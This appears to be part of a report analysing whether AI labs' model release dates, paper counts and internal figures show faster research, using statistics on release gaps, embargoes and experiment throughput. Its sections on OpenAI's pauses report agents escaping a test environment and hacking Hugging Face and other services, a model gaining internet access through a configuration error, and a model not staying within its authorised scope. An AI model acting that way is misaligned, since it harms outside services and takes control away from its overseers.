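| Google | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Under the milder rule, OpenAI's rate is flat, at five a year in 2024 and 2025 and 4.5 in 2026. Anthropic's doubles from three a year to six, and Google's goes from three to four and back to three. The figures for 2023 mean little, because each lab's first model in the table automatically counts as beating its predecessors. SwiftAlerts found two labs accelerating, but under this rule only Anthropic is.

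The record count is also flawed, because it leaves out progress by labs that don't take the overall lead. Anthropic improved on its own best model five times in 2025 but never took the overall lead, so it scores zero for that year under the stricter rule. Chinese labs score zero in every year because, as Epoch AI notes, every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has come from the United States. DeepSeek could double its release rate without changing the overall record count.

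Some of the records were set by very small margins. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.29 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score. Epoch AI recalculates the index as it adds models and benchmarks, which can reverse a close result. In an earlier edition of the table, Claude Fable 5 was slightly behind GPT-5.5 Pro, so it set no record, but by September it was slightly ahead. Tiers still affect the counts a little, because two of the seven records in 2025 were set by "Pro" versions of models that OpenAI had already released. Without OpenAI's Pro versions, the counts for 2024, 2025 and the first eight months of 2026 would be six, five and four.

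The choice of index matters much more. Keenable reports a similar series based on a different index, from the website temperature2.com. The gap between record-setting models, averaged over the latest five records, fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 days at the end of 2025, then rose to 28 by July 2026. On Epoch AI's index, the average of the latest five gaps was 58 days at the end of 2024, 48 at the end of 2025 and 41 in June 2026. The two series use nearly the same rule, but the average gap shrank during 2025 by about 89% on Keenable's chosen index and about 17% on Epoch AI's.

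### Why the latest gap is always too short

The investment firm ARK reports that the median gap between OpenAI releases fell from 170.5 days to 84.5, then 58, then 49. The first two medians end in .5, so each must be the midpoint of two middle values and come from an even number of gaps. If each figure covers one calendar year, the 170.5-day median is probably based on only two gaps. Readers would need the list of models ARK counted to judge the trend.

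The median gap between releases can exaggerate how much a lab's release rate has risen. According to Epoch AI's table, OpenAI released models on eight dates in 2024, ten in 2025 and six by 1 September 2026, a yearly rate of nine. The median gap fell from 51.5 days in 2024 to 41 in 2025 and 32.5 in 2026. Between 2024 and 2026, the gap shrank by 37%, while the yearly rate rose by only about 12%.

One reason is that OpenAI began to spread releases within a model family over more dates. The smaller versions of GPT-5.4 came 12 days after the main model, and GPT-5.5 Instant came 12 days after GPT-5.5. These two short gaps, out of six, are enough to lower the median.

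The other reason is that a median of completed gaps leaves out the one still unfinished on 1 September. OpenAI's last release before that date was on 9 July, so this gap will be at least 54 days long. Including it raises the 2026 median from 32.5 to 37 days. The gap's final length won't change that result, because 54 days is already longer than the median.

Leaving out the unfinished gap since a lab's last release usually makes the latest period look faster than it was. Long gaps cover more days, so the day someone collects the data is more likely to fall inside one. Earlier years don't have this problem, since all their gaps have ended. Estimates of the lag between a paper on a method and its use in a large model have a similar bias, because the slowest recent cases are also missing.

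According to LM Market Cap, Alibaba had released 11 models in 180 days, with an average gap of 13 days, but its latest release was 44 days old. Counting those 44 days as another gap raises the average to about 16 days. Dividing 180 days by 11 releases gives almost the same answer and is simpler, so a count per year is usually safer than a median gap.

### Could a doubling be chance?

Suppose a lab releases 4 models in one year and 8 in the next. The usual way to test whether its underlying release rate has changed is to assume a Poisson model, in which releases happen independently at a constant average rate, so the number in any one year varies by chance.

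If the true release rate were the same in both years, each of the 12 releases would be equally likely to fall in either year, like the toss of a fair coin. Of the 4,096 possible sequences of 12 tosses, 794 have 8 or more heads, so the one-sided *p*-value is 794/4,096, or 0.19. A lab that released 12 models over two years at an unchanged rate would show a jump at least this large almost one time in five.

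The rate ratio is 8/4 = 2. The share of releases that fell in the second year is 8/12, with an exact 95% interval of 0.349 to 0.901. Dividing each limit by one minus itself gives an interval for the rate ratio of about 0.54 to 9.1. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a near-halving of the lab's release rate to a ninefold increase.

The first year's count of 4 is as uncertain as the second year's 8. A common mistake is to treat the 4 as the exact true rate. A Poisson process with that rate would produce 8 or more with probability about 0.05, which makes the evidence of a speedup look much stronger than it is.

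Most of the claims about single labs are not statistically significant. If "roughly tripled" means that Anthropic went from two releases a year to six, the *p*-value is 0.14. Under the milder record rule, Anthropic's increase from three releases in 2024 to four in the first eight months of 2026 has a *p*-value of 0.29. A doubling reaches the conventional 0.05 threshold only at about 10 releases followed by 20, and most labs would have fewer flagship releases than that.

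Looking at several labs makes chance findings more likely. If five labs hadn't changed their release pace, and each had a 19% chance of showing a jump that large anyway, the chance that at least one did would be about 66%. SwiftAlerts at least named its two labs in advance, because it was testing Mollick's remark, but Mollick had presumably seen the same releases.

Pooled counts are large enough to show a statistically significant increase. The rise from 55 to 84 in Keenable's data has a *p*-value below 0.01. But this only shows that the pool as a whole grew, and additional labs or model tiers could explain the growth.

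The Poisson model describes releases poorly because labs plan them. A company that launched a flagship last week is unlikely to launch another this week, so releases are more evenly spaced than independent events would be. In a Poisson process, the standard deviation of the gaps equals their mean. The 16 completed gaps between records from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Fable 5 have a mean of 52 days and a standard deviation of 25 days, about half what a Poisson process would produce.

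If releases are more evenly spaced than in a Poisson process, yearly counts vary less by chance, and the Poisson test understates the evidence for a change. When the standard deviation of the gaps between releases is half their mean, the variance of the counts over a long period is about a quarter of the Poisson value. For 4 releases followed by 8, a rough approximation that reproduces the Poisson p-value of 0.19 then gives about 0.04, so the doubling would look like a real change in cadence.

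Clustering has the opposite effect. Labs launch model families over several dates, and rivals often launch within days of each other. For example, xAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, and OpenAI and Meta both released models the next day. If clusters doubled the variance instead, the *p*-value for the same two years would rise to about 0.27. A single lab's flagships are probably spaced too evenly for the Poisson model, and a pooled list of every version may well be too clustered. Two years of data are too little to estimate a single lab's variance.

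If a lab releases a model exactly once a quarter and then switches to eight a year, no statistical test is needed to show that its cadence has changed. The lab could make this switch without changing its research cycle, by releasing smaller improvements more often.

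## Why can releases speed up or stop while research does not?

Release dates depend on how many models a lab develops at once, how much it puts into each release and how long it holds back a finished model. All of these can change while cycle time stays the same. In the summer of 2026, Google released new versions of its small Flash model at shorter and shorter intervals while repeatedly missing deadlines for its flagship. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, and the pause barely shows in its release dates.

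### Several models in development at once

If a lab develops *k* models at a time, staggers them evenly, and takes *T* months to develop and release each one, it releases a model every *T*/*k* months. This follows from Little's law, applied here to models instead of experiments. If each model takes 12 months, a lab developing two at a time releases one every 6 months, and a lab developing four at a time releases one every 3 months, though each model still takes a year.

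Development can also speed up without releases becoming more frequent. If the lab with four 12-month lines closes two of them and halves the development time of the others, it still releases a model every 3 months.

Lines need not be evenly staggered. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents one model for the hardest projects and another for everyday work, and the company released both on 17 November 2026, according to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. Google spread three Gemini 4 models over nine days that month: Carbon on 10 November, Hydrogen on the 12th and Neon on the 18th, by the dates in Jagran Josh's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon to Replace Argon* (2026). (The article includes a post about Neon's launch by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, from the 18th, so Willison's date of 23 November is probably too late.)

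A lab can also update its model lines at very different speeds. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May, 3.6 on 21 July, 3.7 on 13 August and 3.8 on 2 September, with gaps of 63, 23 and 20 days. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) cites Wall Street Journal reporting that Flash models need less computing capacity to modify than the larger Pro models, which lets several research teams test different approaches in parallel.

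The research cycle for Flash may have become shorter. Google wrote that long-running loops of AI agents, which evaluate and refine the models, had "further accelerated" version 3.8. It has also begun to present the pace of Flash releases as a sign of progress towards recursive self-improvement. But extra teams would make releases more frequent even if each experiment took as long as it did in May. We also can't tell from the 20-day gap when work on version 3.8 began. Shao writes that the release followed months of investment in coding and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks).

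### Smaller steps and repackaged models

If a lab's models improve steadily by 12 points a year on some index, the lab can release one model a year that is 12 points better or one a month that is 1 point better. Switching from the first schedule to the second cuts the gap between releases from 365 days to about 30 without any change in the research. Segreto suspects that labs have done something like this, which can be checked by comparing the gain per release.

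Gains are hard to compare, though, because a model can also score higher by doing more work on each task. According to Artificial Analysis figures that Shao cites, Gemini 3.8 Flash at its high reasoning setting cost about 40% more per task than 3.7 Flash, even though token prices were the same. It produced 30% more output and took more turns. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra work, although getting a model to use that extra work well can take research too.

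Labs can also get several releases out of one piece of research. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model, the first with extra safeguards for general use and the second for a small number of trusted partners. A lab can also train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, which is called distillation. Neon came out eight days after Carbon, and Jagran Josh describes it as adapted directly from Carbon but does not say how. These versions take some work, but much of the research behind them was already finished.

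### The wait between internal use and release

Release lag affects the gap between releases only when it changes:

gap between releases = gap between the dates of internal availability + change in release lag

Suppose a lab's staff get a new model every 90 days. If the lab releases the first model after a lag of 60 days and the second after a lag of 30, the two releases are only 60 days apart. If the lag then stays at 30 days, the next gap is 90 days again. Over ten gaps, that cut in the lag shortens the average by 3 days, so changes in lag mainly distort comparisons of a few recent releases.

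Labs seldom disclose when a model became usable internally. For four models of 2026, there is at least a date by which it was.

| Model | In use inside the lab | Access outside | Release lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | from 24 February (early version) | 7 April, partners only | 42 days to partner access |
| GPT-6 Astra | apparently by 7 August | from 3 September, in stages | at least 27 days |
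| Gemini 4 Argon | by 30 September | 30 September for partners, 13 October for everyone | at least 13 days |
| Gemini 3.5 Pro | by 19 May | no general release; Google had dropped it by 30 September | none to measure |

Anthropic's staff got an early version of Mythos Preview after a 24-hour alignment review, a check for signs that the model might act against its developers' intentions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, a report on its abilities and risks, is dated 7 April, 42 days after staff got access. Even then, only selected partners could use the model, so the 42 days are not strictly the delay before release. The general public had to wait until 9 June for a newer model, Fable 5, 105 days after staff began using Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* marks Mythos Preview's internal access and release separately in its charts, and the company polled its researchers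 in March about how much the model helped them. A model can therefore start to affect a lab's own research well before its release date.

The figures for the other models are weaker. On 7 August, OpenAI extended its monitoring from training and evaluation to all use of Astra with tools, which suggests that staff were already working with it. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* reports that Google was already using Argon for quantum computing research and for moving code between systems when it announced the model. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced general access 13 days later, but the internal work must have started before the first announcement, so the true lag is longer than 13 days. We can't tell from four models with such different starting points whether lags are getting shorter.

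Safety testing can lengthen the lag. The Business Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* reports that Google gave Argon to cybersecurity partners first and took part in a voluntary US government process for access to models before release. If a lab starts adding a two-week review before each release, the gap before the next release grows by two weeks. Later gaps return to normal as long as the review stays the same length.

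Competition can shorten the lag. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) describes labs updating their models at a frenetic pace to get ahead of each other. Axios' *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash came out amid a flurry of releases by American and Chinese rivals. Launching a model three weeks early shortens the gap before it by three weeks and, if the next launch stays on schedule, lengthens the gap after it by the same amount. Neither article shows that a lab moved a launch date, so how much this effect matters is a guess.

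A lab may also finish a large model but lack the chips to serve it to customers. Google's APIs processed about 22 billion tokens a minute in the second quarter of 2026, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier, and the company said its computing supply was constrained. Shao sees this as a commercial reason for Google to concentrate on Flash. Gemini 3.5 Pro, however, was reportedly delayed because of its performance.

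### OpenAI's two pauses

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents had broken out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI shut down a service that its training runs depended on, then restored it with more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy.

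Other research continued, and some work resumed fairly quickly under new controls, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, but smaller training runs and evaluations were under way. Astra-class models, the most capable ones, also remained in use. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing for reinforcement learning experiments on them went to testing the safety and security improvements.

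An outsider could hardly have detected the pause from release dates. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 56 days later. That gap was longer than the company's median of 32.5 days earlier in 2026, but close to its median of 51.5 days in 2024, when there was no such pause.

Data on computing use are better evidence of what the researchers did. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research environments because preliminary evidence suggested it might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI reported in September that, in the week after the restriction, the allocation of GPUs (the chips that train and run models) to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the decline.

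The other models must have started with about 2.9 times as many GPUs as the Astra class, because their 17.2% rise made up 85% of the Astra class's 59.2% fall. That means that for every 100 GPUs allocated before the restrictions, about 25 went to Astra-class models and about 75 to other models. Afterwards, Astra-class models had about 10 and other models had about 87. The total fell by only about 2%.

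The most likely explanation is that researchers kept most of their computing capacity and used it for something else. OpenAI calls the pattern "consistent with substitution" and says researchers reported finding other uses for the chips. But the figures cover only one week and only the reinforcement learning workloads that the company analysed. The July shutdown had also already sharply reduced computing for reinforcement learning, so the steady total in August was not a return to normal.

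The figures also don't show that the substitute experiments were worth as much as the originals. Researchers presumably chose Astra for a reason, and some questions about the most capable model may be impossible to answer with a weaker one. But if a small model can settle a question, moving the experiment may have sacrificed little. OpenAI writes that meeting the new security standards "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". The cycle became longer for experiments that had to wait until their software met those standards, but experiments that moved to another model may have been just as fast as before. OpenAI gives no durations for either.

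The second pause came in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, outsiders could not tell from the company's statements that training had resumed.

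The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The public series therefore goes from GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, a gap of 75 days. If GPT-6.1 Astra had come out in mid-October, the same research would have produced two gaps of five or six weeks each. Rojas reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. Outsiders can't tell how much of that gain the withheld model already had.

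### Google's missing flagship

Google launched Gemini 3.5 Flash in May and said that staff were already using 3.5 Pro, which it planned to release the following month (Google, *Gemini 3.5*). In late June, Google added more programming examples to the training data, but the model improved less than expected and the company then restarted training, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Business Today's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro delayed; Performance falls short of expectations* (2026). On 21 July, Google released three smaller models and said 3.5 Pro was still in testing (Axios, *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models*, 2026). By 30 September, it had given up on releasing 3.5 Pro and announced Argon, a larger model, instead.

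Researchers were still testing ideas during these months, such as the new programming data. According to the Wall Street Journal, Google also discarded several internal candidates for 3.5 Pro because they did not improve enough on Flash. The small model's rapid progress may thus have helped prevent the large one's release, since each new Flash made it harder to justify releasing a slower, more expensive model.

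Research on the flagship may still have slowed during the delay. The Business Times reported that in that time Google reorganised its DeepMind lab, the lab's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, stepped aside, and several leaders of the Gemini project left. This upheaval could have slowed the work, as could the larger models' need for more computing. Flash's release dates alone would suggest that Google was accelerating, while Pro's would suggest that it had stalled.

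### When release dates are informative

Release dates are more useful when other influences on their timing stay constant. Ideally, the releases come from one model line, with similar gains each time, similar costs per task and the same testing rules. If the gap between them falls from 120 days to 90 and stays there for several releases, the lab has probably become faster at some part of its work.

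Few model lines come close to this. Gemini Flash has four releases in a row, but its cost per task has changed and several teams work on it in parallel. OpenAI's Astra line has a withheld model in the middle. Anthropic's Fable line is the most regular of the three, with version 5 released on 9 June, 5.1 on 1 September and 5.2 by 18 November. The first gap was 84 days and the second at most 78, so there is no sign of a large acceleration, although two gaps are very little evidence. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* includes results for both Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so their gains can be compared on the same tests. Artificial Analysis changed its index between September and November, so scores from those two months are not directly comparable.

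Even if the gap between releases fell from 120 days to 90 and stayed there, we could not work out the lab's experiment cycle time from that alone. The lab might have saved the 30 days by training on more chips or by integrating accepted ideas sooner. If faster experiments did save the time, the amount saved would depend on how many had to run one after another. Halving a 10-day cycle saves 30 days if each release needs six successive experiments, but only 5 days if it needs one.

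## What can the number of published papers show?

The number of papers a lab publishes depends on how fast it does research, but also on which results it chooses to publish and how long it waits. A change in either choice can outweigh any change in research speed, so papers may be no better than models as a proxy for the lab's cycle time, even though they describe research directly.

### From a result to a paper

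The researcher in the earlier example had an idea about the order of mathematics problems on 2 March and an answer on 12 March. The public learns of it only if the lab decides to write it up. If she has a draft and all internal approvals by 15 April, and the lab then holds the paper back for six months, it appears on 15 October on arXiv, a server for preprints (papers posted before peer review). That is 227 days after she had the idea and a month after the release of the model that uses it. A conference would add several more months for reviewing and the wait until the event.

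These delays affect when a paper appears. The number of papers loses contact with cycle time earlier, when the lab selects what to write up:

papers per year = experiments finished per year × share of them that the lab publishes ÷ experiments per paper

A lab that finishes 2,000 experiments a year, publishes a tenth of them and puts 20 in each paper produces 10 papers. If it finishes 4,000 the next year but publishes only a twentieth, it still produces 10. Even if the share of experiments published and the number in each paper stayed the same, the number of papers would reflect throughput but not cycle time.

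Google DeepMind reportedly became more selective about which papers it published in 2025. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) summarises a Financial Times report that cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists and described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. The new rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company now publishing its papers on the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

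The vetting also seems to have affected which findings DeepMind published. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, DeepMind held back work that showed Google's own models performing worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. All these articles are based on the same newspaper report, so they count as one piece of evidence.

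An embargo distorts yearly counts even if every paper is eventually published. Suppose a lab publishes 10 papers a month and on 1 April starts holding each one back for six months. It publishes 30 papers from January to March, none from April to September, and 30 from October to December. The total falls from 120 to 60 that year and returns to 120 the next, even though the lab did the same amount of research throughout.

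DeepMind has changed in other ways since then. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* cites a July 2026 Financial Times analysis, which found that Google had reassigned most of the original AlphaFold authors within a year. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and its papers are among DeepMind's best known. Employees told Fortune (2026) that the leadership changes in August pulled DeepMind closer to the rest of Google. Neither change concerns publication rules, but a company that moves scientists away from work it used to publish will produce fewer papers whatever its rules are.

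### How much do the labs publish?

Companies' share of published papers depends heavily on what counts as a company's paper. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) sorted 14,805 AI preprints that appeared on arXiv in 2022 by their authors' employers. Companies alone wrote 822 of them. Another 3,186 were mixed collaborations, and 4,438 had too little information to classify. The companies' share is 5.6% if only their own papers count, and about 27% if mixed papers count too, assuming each has a company author.

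A third option is to divide each paper among its authors' institutions, as *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) does. A paper with two authors at Anthropic and eight at universities then adds roughly 0.2 to Anthropic's total. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) uses a looser rule, counting a paper for a company if either the paper or an author's profile for that year names the company. A paper published in January may therefore count for a lab that its author joined in June.

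The best-known count comes from Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026). It uses OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, and software that identifies AI papers from their titles and abstracts.

| Count | What makes it a company paper | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|
| *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, preprints of 2022 | company authors only | 5.6% |
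| The same preprints | any company author | about 27% |
| Stanford HAI, all AI publications of 2024 | affiliation in OpenAlex, leaving out unknowns | 11.5% |
| *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, generative AI, January 2020 to March 2025 | companies' fraction of each paper, selected companies and universities | 29% |

Estimates of growth differ as much as estimates of shares do. Stanford HAI found 6.3% more AI publications in 2024 than in 2023, while *Structural shifts* reports that the number of AI preprints grew by over 50%. Stanford HAI's index came out in April 2026, but its publication data end in 2024, so it can't show any effect of the coding agents of 2026.

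Figures for individual labs are even scarcer. *Investigating Industry--Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extracted affiliations from the PDFs of papers at leading conferences. Its ranking, which apparently covers papers that companies wrote with universities, gives Alibaba 544 papers, Tencent 203, Meta 98 and Google 57. Amazon is tenth with 21, and OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek are not in the top ten. The counts depend on which conferences the study covers and how often each company works with universities, so they don't show that Alibaba does ten times as much AI research as Google.

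Conference counts also leave out what labs publish on their own websites, such as Anthropic's system cards and OpenAI's posts about its research. A technical report counts as one paper even when it describes the work behind an entire model, as Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 does.

Several studies agree that companies' share of published AI research has fallen. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) looked at five AI conferences and found that the share of papers with a company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then declined notably. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) counted by funding and found a 14% decline in the share since 2020, even as other researchers engaged more with industry-funded work. Among the 100 most-cited papers of each year, Stanford HAI attributes 19 to industry in 2022 and 6 in 2024. (Google alone contributed to seven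 in 2024. That is possible because papers by companies and universities together form a separate category.)

Companies' share of papers can fall even if they publish more. *Structural shifts* reports that academic output rose by 54% in 2024, so a company that published 30% more papers would still have had a smaller share. The list of most-cited papers is better evidence of a decline because its length is fixed, but it may change as recent papers gather more citations.

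### What economists learned from patents and papers

Economists had the same difficulty with patents long before AI labs existed. Zvi Griliches surveyed their work in *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators* (1990). Firms that spend more on research and development also obtain more patents. This relationship is strong across firms but much weaker within one firm from year to year, which is the comparison an outsider would need to tell whether a lab is speeding up. Griliches also showed that American patent grants dropped in 1979 because the patent office lacked the money to print patents it had already approved.

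Patents differ in value, too. China accounted for 74% of the AI patents granted in 2024 and the United States for 12%, according to Stanford HAI. But for the period from 2010 to 2024, American patents received over half of all citations from later AI patents.

Companies can publish fewer papers while they continue to invent. Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi, in *The Decline of Science in Corporate R&D* (2018), found that company scientists published less and less between 1980 and 2006, while the value of the firms' patents held up. They concluded that large firms had moved away from science and had not just become more secretive. By contrast, there is direct testimony about secrecy at Google DeepMind.

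In *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (2021), Arora, Belenzon and Lia Sheer found that firms produced more scientific research when their own inventions used the results, and less when rivals' inventions did. This suggests that faster research could reduce the number of papers. If a rival can test and copy a published idea in three days instead of three weeks, a lab has a stronger reason to keep the idea to itself. We therefore can't be sure whether a shorter research cycle would raise or lower the count.

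### Papers that AI helped to write

AI can also raise the number of papers by making them quicker to write. If the researcher in the example could write her draft in a day instead of three weeks, she might publish results she would otherwise have left unpublished, even though her experiments would still take 10 days.

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* counts 743 arXiv submissions in combinatorics in July 2026, up from 377 in January and a monthly average of 368 in 2025. METR warns that this count does not measure discoveries. It also checked several well-known lists of open problems and found three problems that people had solved with AI help in 2026, which it considers weak evidence of acceleration.

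It is uncertain how much of the increase is due to AI. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. If combinatorics papers in July acknowledged AI at the same rate as all mathematics preprints in August, about 186 of the 743 did so. That is only half of the increase of 375 papers over the 2025 average, and some of the 186 would have appeared without AI. Either many authors used AI without saying so, or something else contributed to the increase.

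A count can also mislead because of how a database dates papers. In *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications* (2026), the physicist Chang checked a claim that arXiv submissions in theoretical high-energy physics had roughly doubled. arXiv's search showed 780 for December 2024 and 1,192 for December 2025. But by default it dates each paper by its latest version, so a 2020 paper revised in December 2025 counts as new. When Chang counted by original submission date, most of the increase disappeared.

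Stricter enforcement of rules against careless AI use could lower the number of papers without slowing any research. According to The Aperiodical, a mathematics blog, arXiv bans authors for a year if their paper contains clear evidence that they did not check text from a language model, and afterwards lets them post only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed venue has already accepted.

### 722 manuscripts in one day

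On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. This is nearly as many as the 822 AI preprints that companies wrote on their own in all of 2022. But OpenAI put them on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so a count of arXiv papers wouldn't include them.

The 722 manuscripts belong to 372 families, and one family can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, so there are fewer than 722 separate discoveries, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had presented ten results in a single 249-page manuscript, according to Quartz (2026). Between August and October, OpenAI's output rose by a factor of 722 if we count manuscripts, but by about 37 if we count each family as one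 result. Most of the difference comes from how OpenAI grouped its results into manuscripts.

OpenAI also chose when to release the papers. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that the company had claimed in September to have solved more than 100 open problems, without naming them. One manuscript's file name includes the date 18 September, 18 days before the release. A monthly count of papers would still put all the work in October.

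OpenAI also didn't publish the model's failures. It gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. If each family answered one problem, the published results would cover about 9% of the problems, but we can't treat this as a success rate without knowing what the company left out. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve as well, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

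Some of the published results were wrong. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts and withdrew three the next day because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on it (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, OpenAI revised another 14, and only about 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

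The math results in the release are weak evidence of how long OpenAI takes to test a change to its models, because a mathematical proof needs no training run. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI said that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The three-hour figure measures computing rather than elapsed time, and OpenAI didn't give figures for individual problems. Someone also has to check each proof before the lab can accept it. Sutherland regards the single-prompt claim as unverified until outsiders can use the model.

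### Getting more out of papers

Outsiders can learn more by reading papers than by counting them, for example by counting the experiments in each one. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026), which draws on about 70,000 arXiv papers, treats more papers and more results per paper as separate ways AI could speed up science. If a lab's papers on similar topics went from 5 experiments each to 20, its throughput may well have risen.

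But the number would also rise if the lab switched to smaller experiments or asked an AI agent to add variations that change nothing important. Better reporting also raises the number without any extra experiments, because labs include ones they would once have left out. According to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, company papers have documented the details needed to repeat their work more fully than academic papers since 2018.

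Dates inside technical reports are more valuable because they can give a duration directly. Those in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview allowed an estimate of the model's release lag. A report that gave the dates when a team proposed a change and reached a verdict on it would provide the cycle time for that idea. Labs have little incentive to include such dates, and Stanford HAI finds that they increasingly withhold even training code and dataset sizes. The dates they do give can mislead. For example, the date in the name of OpenAI's manuscript may be when the model found the proof or when someone saved the final version.

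Changes in topic may show where a lab is directing its effort. If a lab that had published on image recognition began publishing on agents that run experiments, it would probably be trying to automate its research. But labs publish only on topics they are willing to discuss. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* finds that companies' papers on safety and reliability concentrate on testing and alignment and say little about risks after deployment. This could reflect the labs' priorities, or their reluctance to publish on problems with products they sell. A drop in DeepMind's papers on proteins could simply result from the AlphaFold reassignments.

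It can also be informative when researchers suddenly stop publishing on a topic. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and correctly concluded that they were working on a bomb. If a lab published regularly on some training method and then stopped, the method might have become commercially important.

A lab can also, by chance, go months without publishing on a topic. If it averages four papers a year on the topic, and they appear independently of each other, the probability of none in a given six months is about 14%. Among 20 such topics, there is about a 95% chance that at least one will have no papers in that period. An embargo like the one reported at DeepMind would stop papers on every strategic topic at once. A lab can also stop publishing on a topic because the idea failed or its main author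 left.

A gap in a lab's publications is easier to interpret when the lab says what it is holding back. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang-Mills theory, a foundation of modern physics, exists in the mathematical sense. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it, so publication was on hold until people had checked it.

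## What do the labs report about their own research speed?

OpenAI and Anthropic both published detailed figures on their own research in 2026. These figures should be better evidence than releases or papers because they come from inside the research process, but most of them measure throughput or effort (how much work people and AI agents put into research) rather than cycle time.

### A record number of experiments at OpenAI

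OpenAI counts how many experiments each active experimenter runs. On 6 September 2026 it reported that the number had risen through the year and that August was the highest month since counting began in January 2025. This measures throughput per person. By Little's law, the average time an experiment takes equals the number under way divided by the rate at which they finish, so throughput can rise while that time falls, stays the same or grows. Suppose a researcher used to have 5 experiments under way and finished one every two days, so each took 10 days. If she now finishes one a day but has 20 under way, each takes 20 days.

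OpenAI's other figures suggest that its researchers are working on more things at once. A growing number of them run four or more agents at the same time. Agents aren't the same as experiments, but a researcher who supervises four agents probably has more experiments under way than one who writes all the code herself.

The increase in experiments is correlated with the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI adds that its compute has also grown significantly since 2025, which could produce the same increase without any help from AI. A lab that doubles its compute can run twice as many experiments of the same size. If its staff grows by 30% over the same period, each researcher runs 54% more experiments, even if each one takes as long as before.

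The size of the experiments may have changed too. In August, the record month, OpenAI's security restrictions moved chips from Astra-class models to other models. If experiments on the other models are smaller, the same chips could finish more of them. This is only a guess, but it's a reason not to conclude much from a single month.

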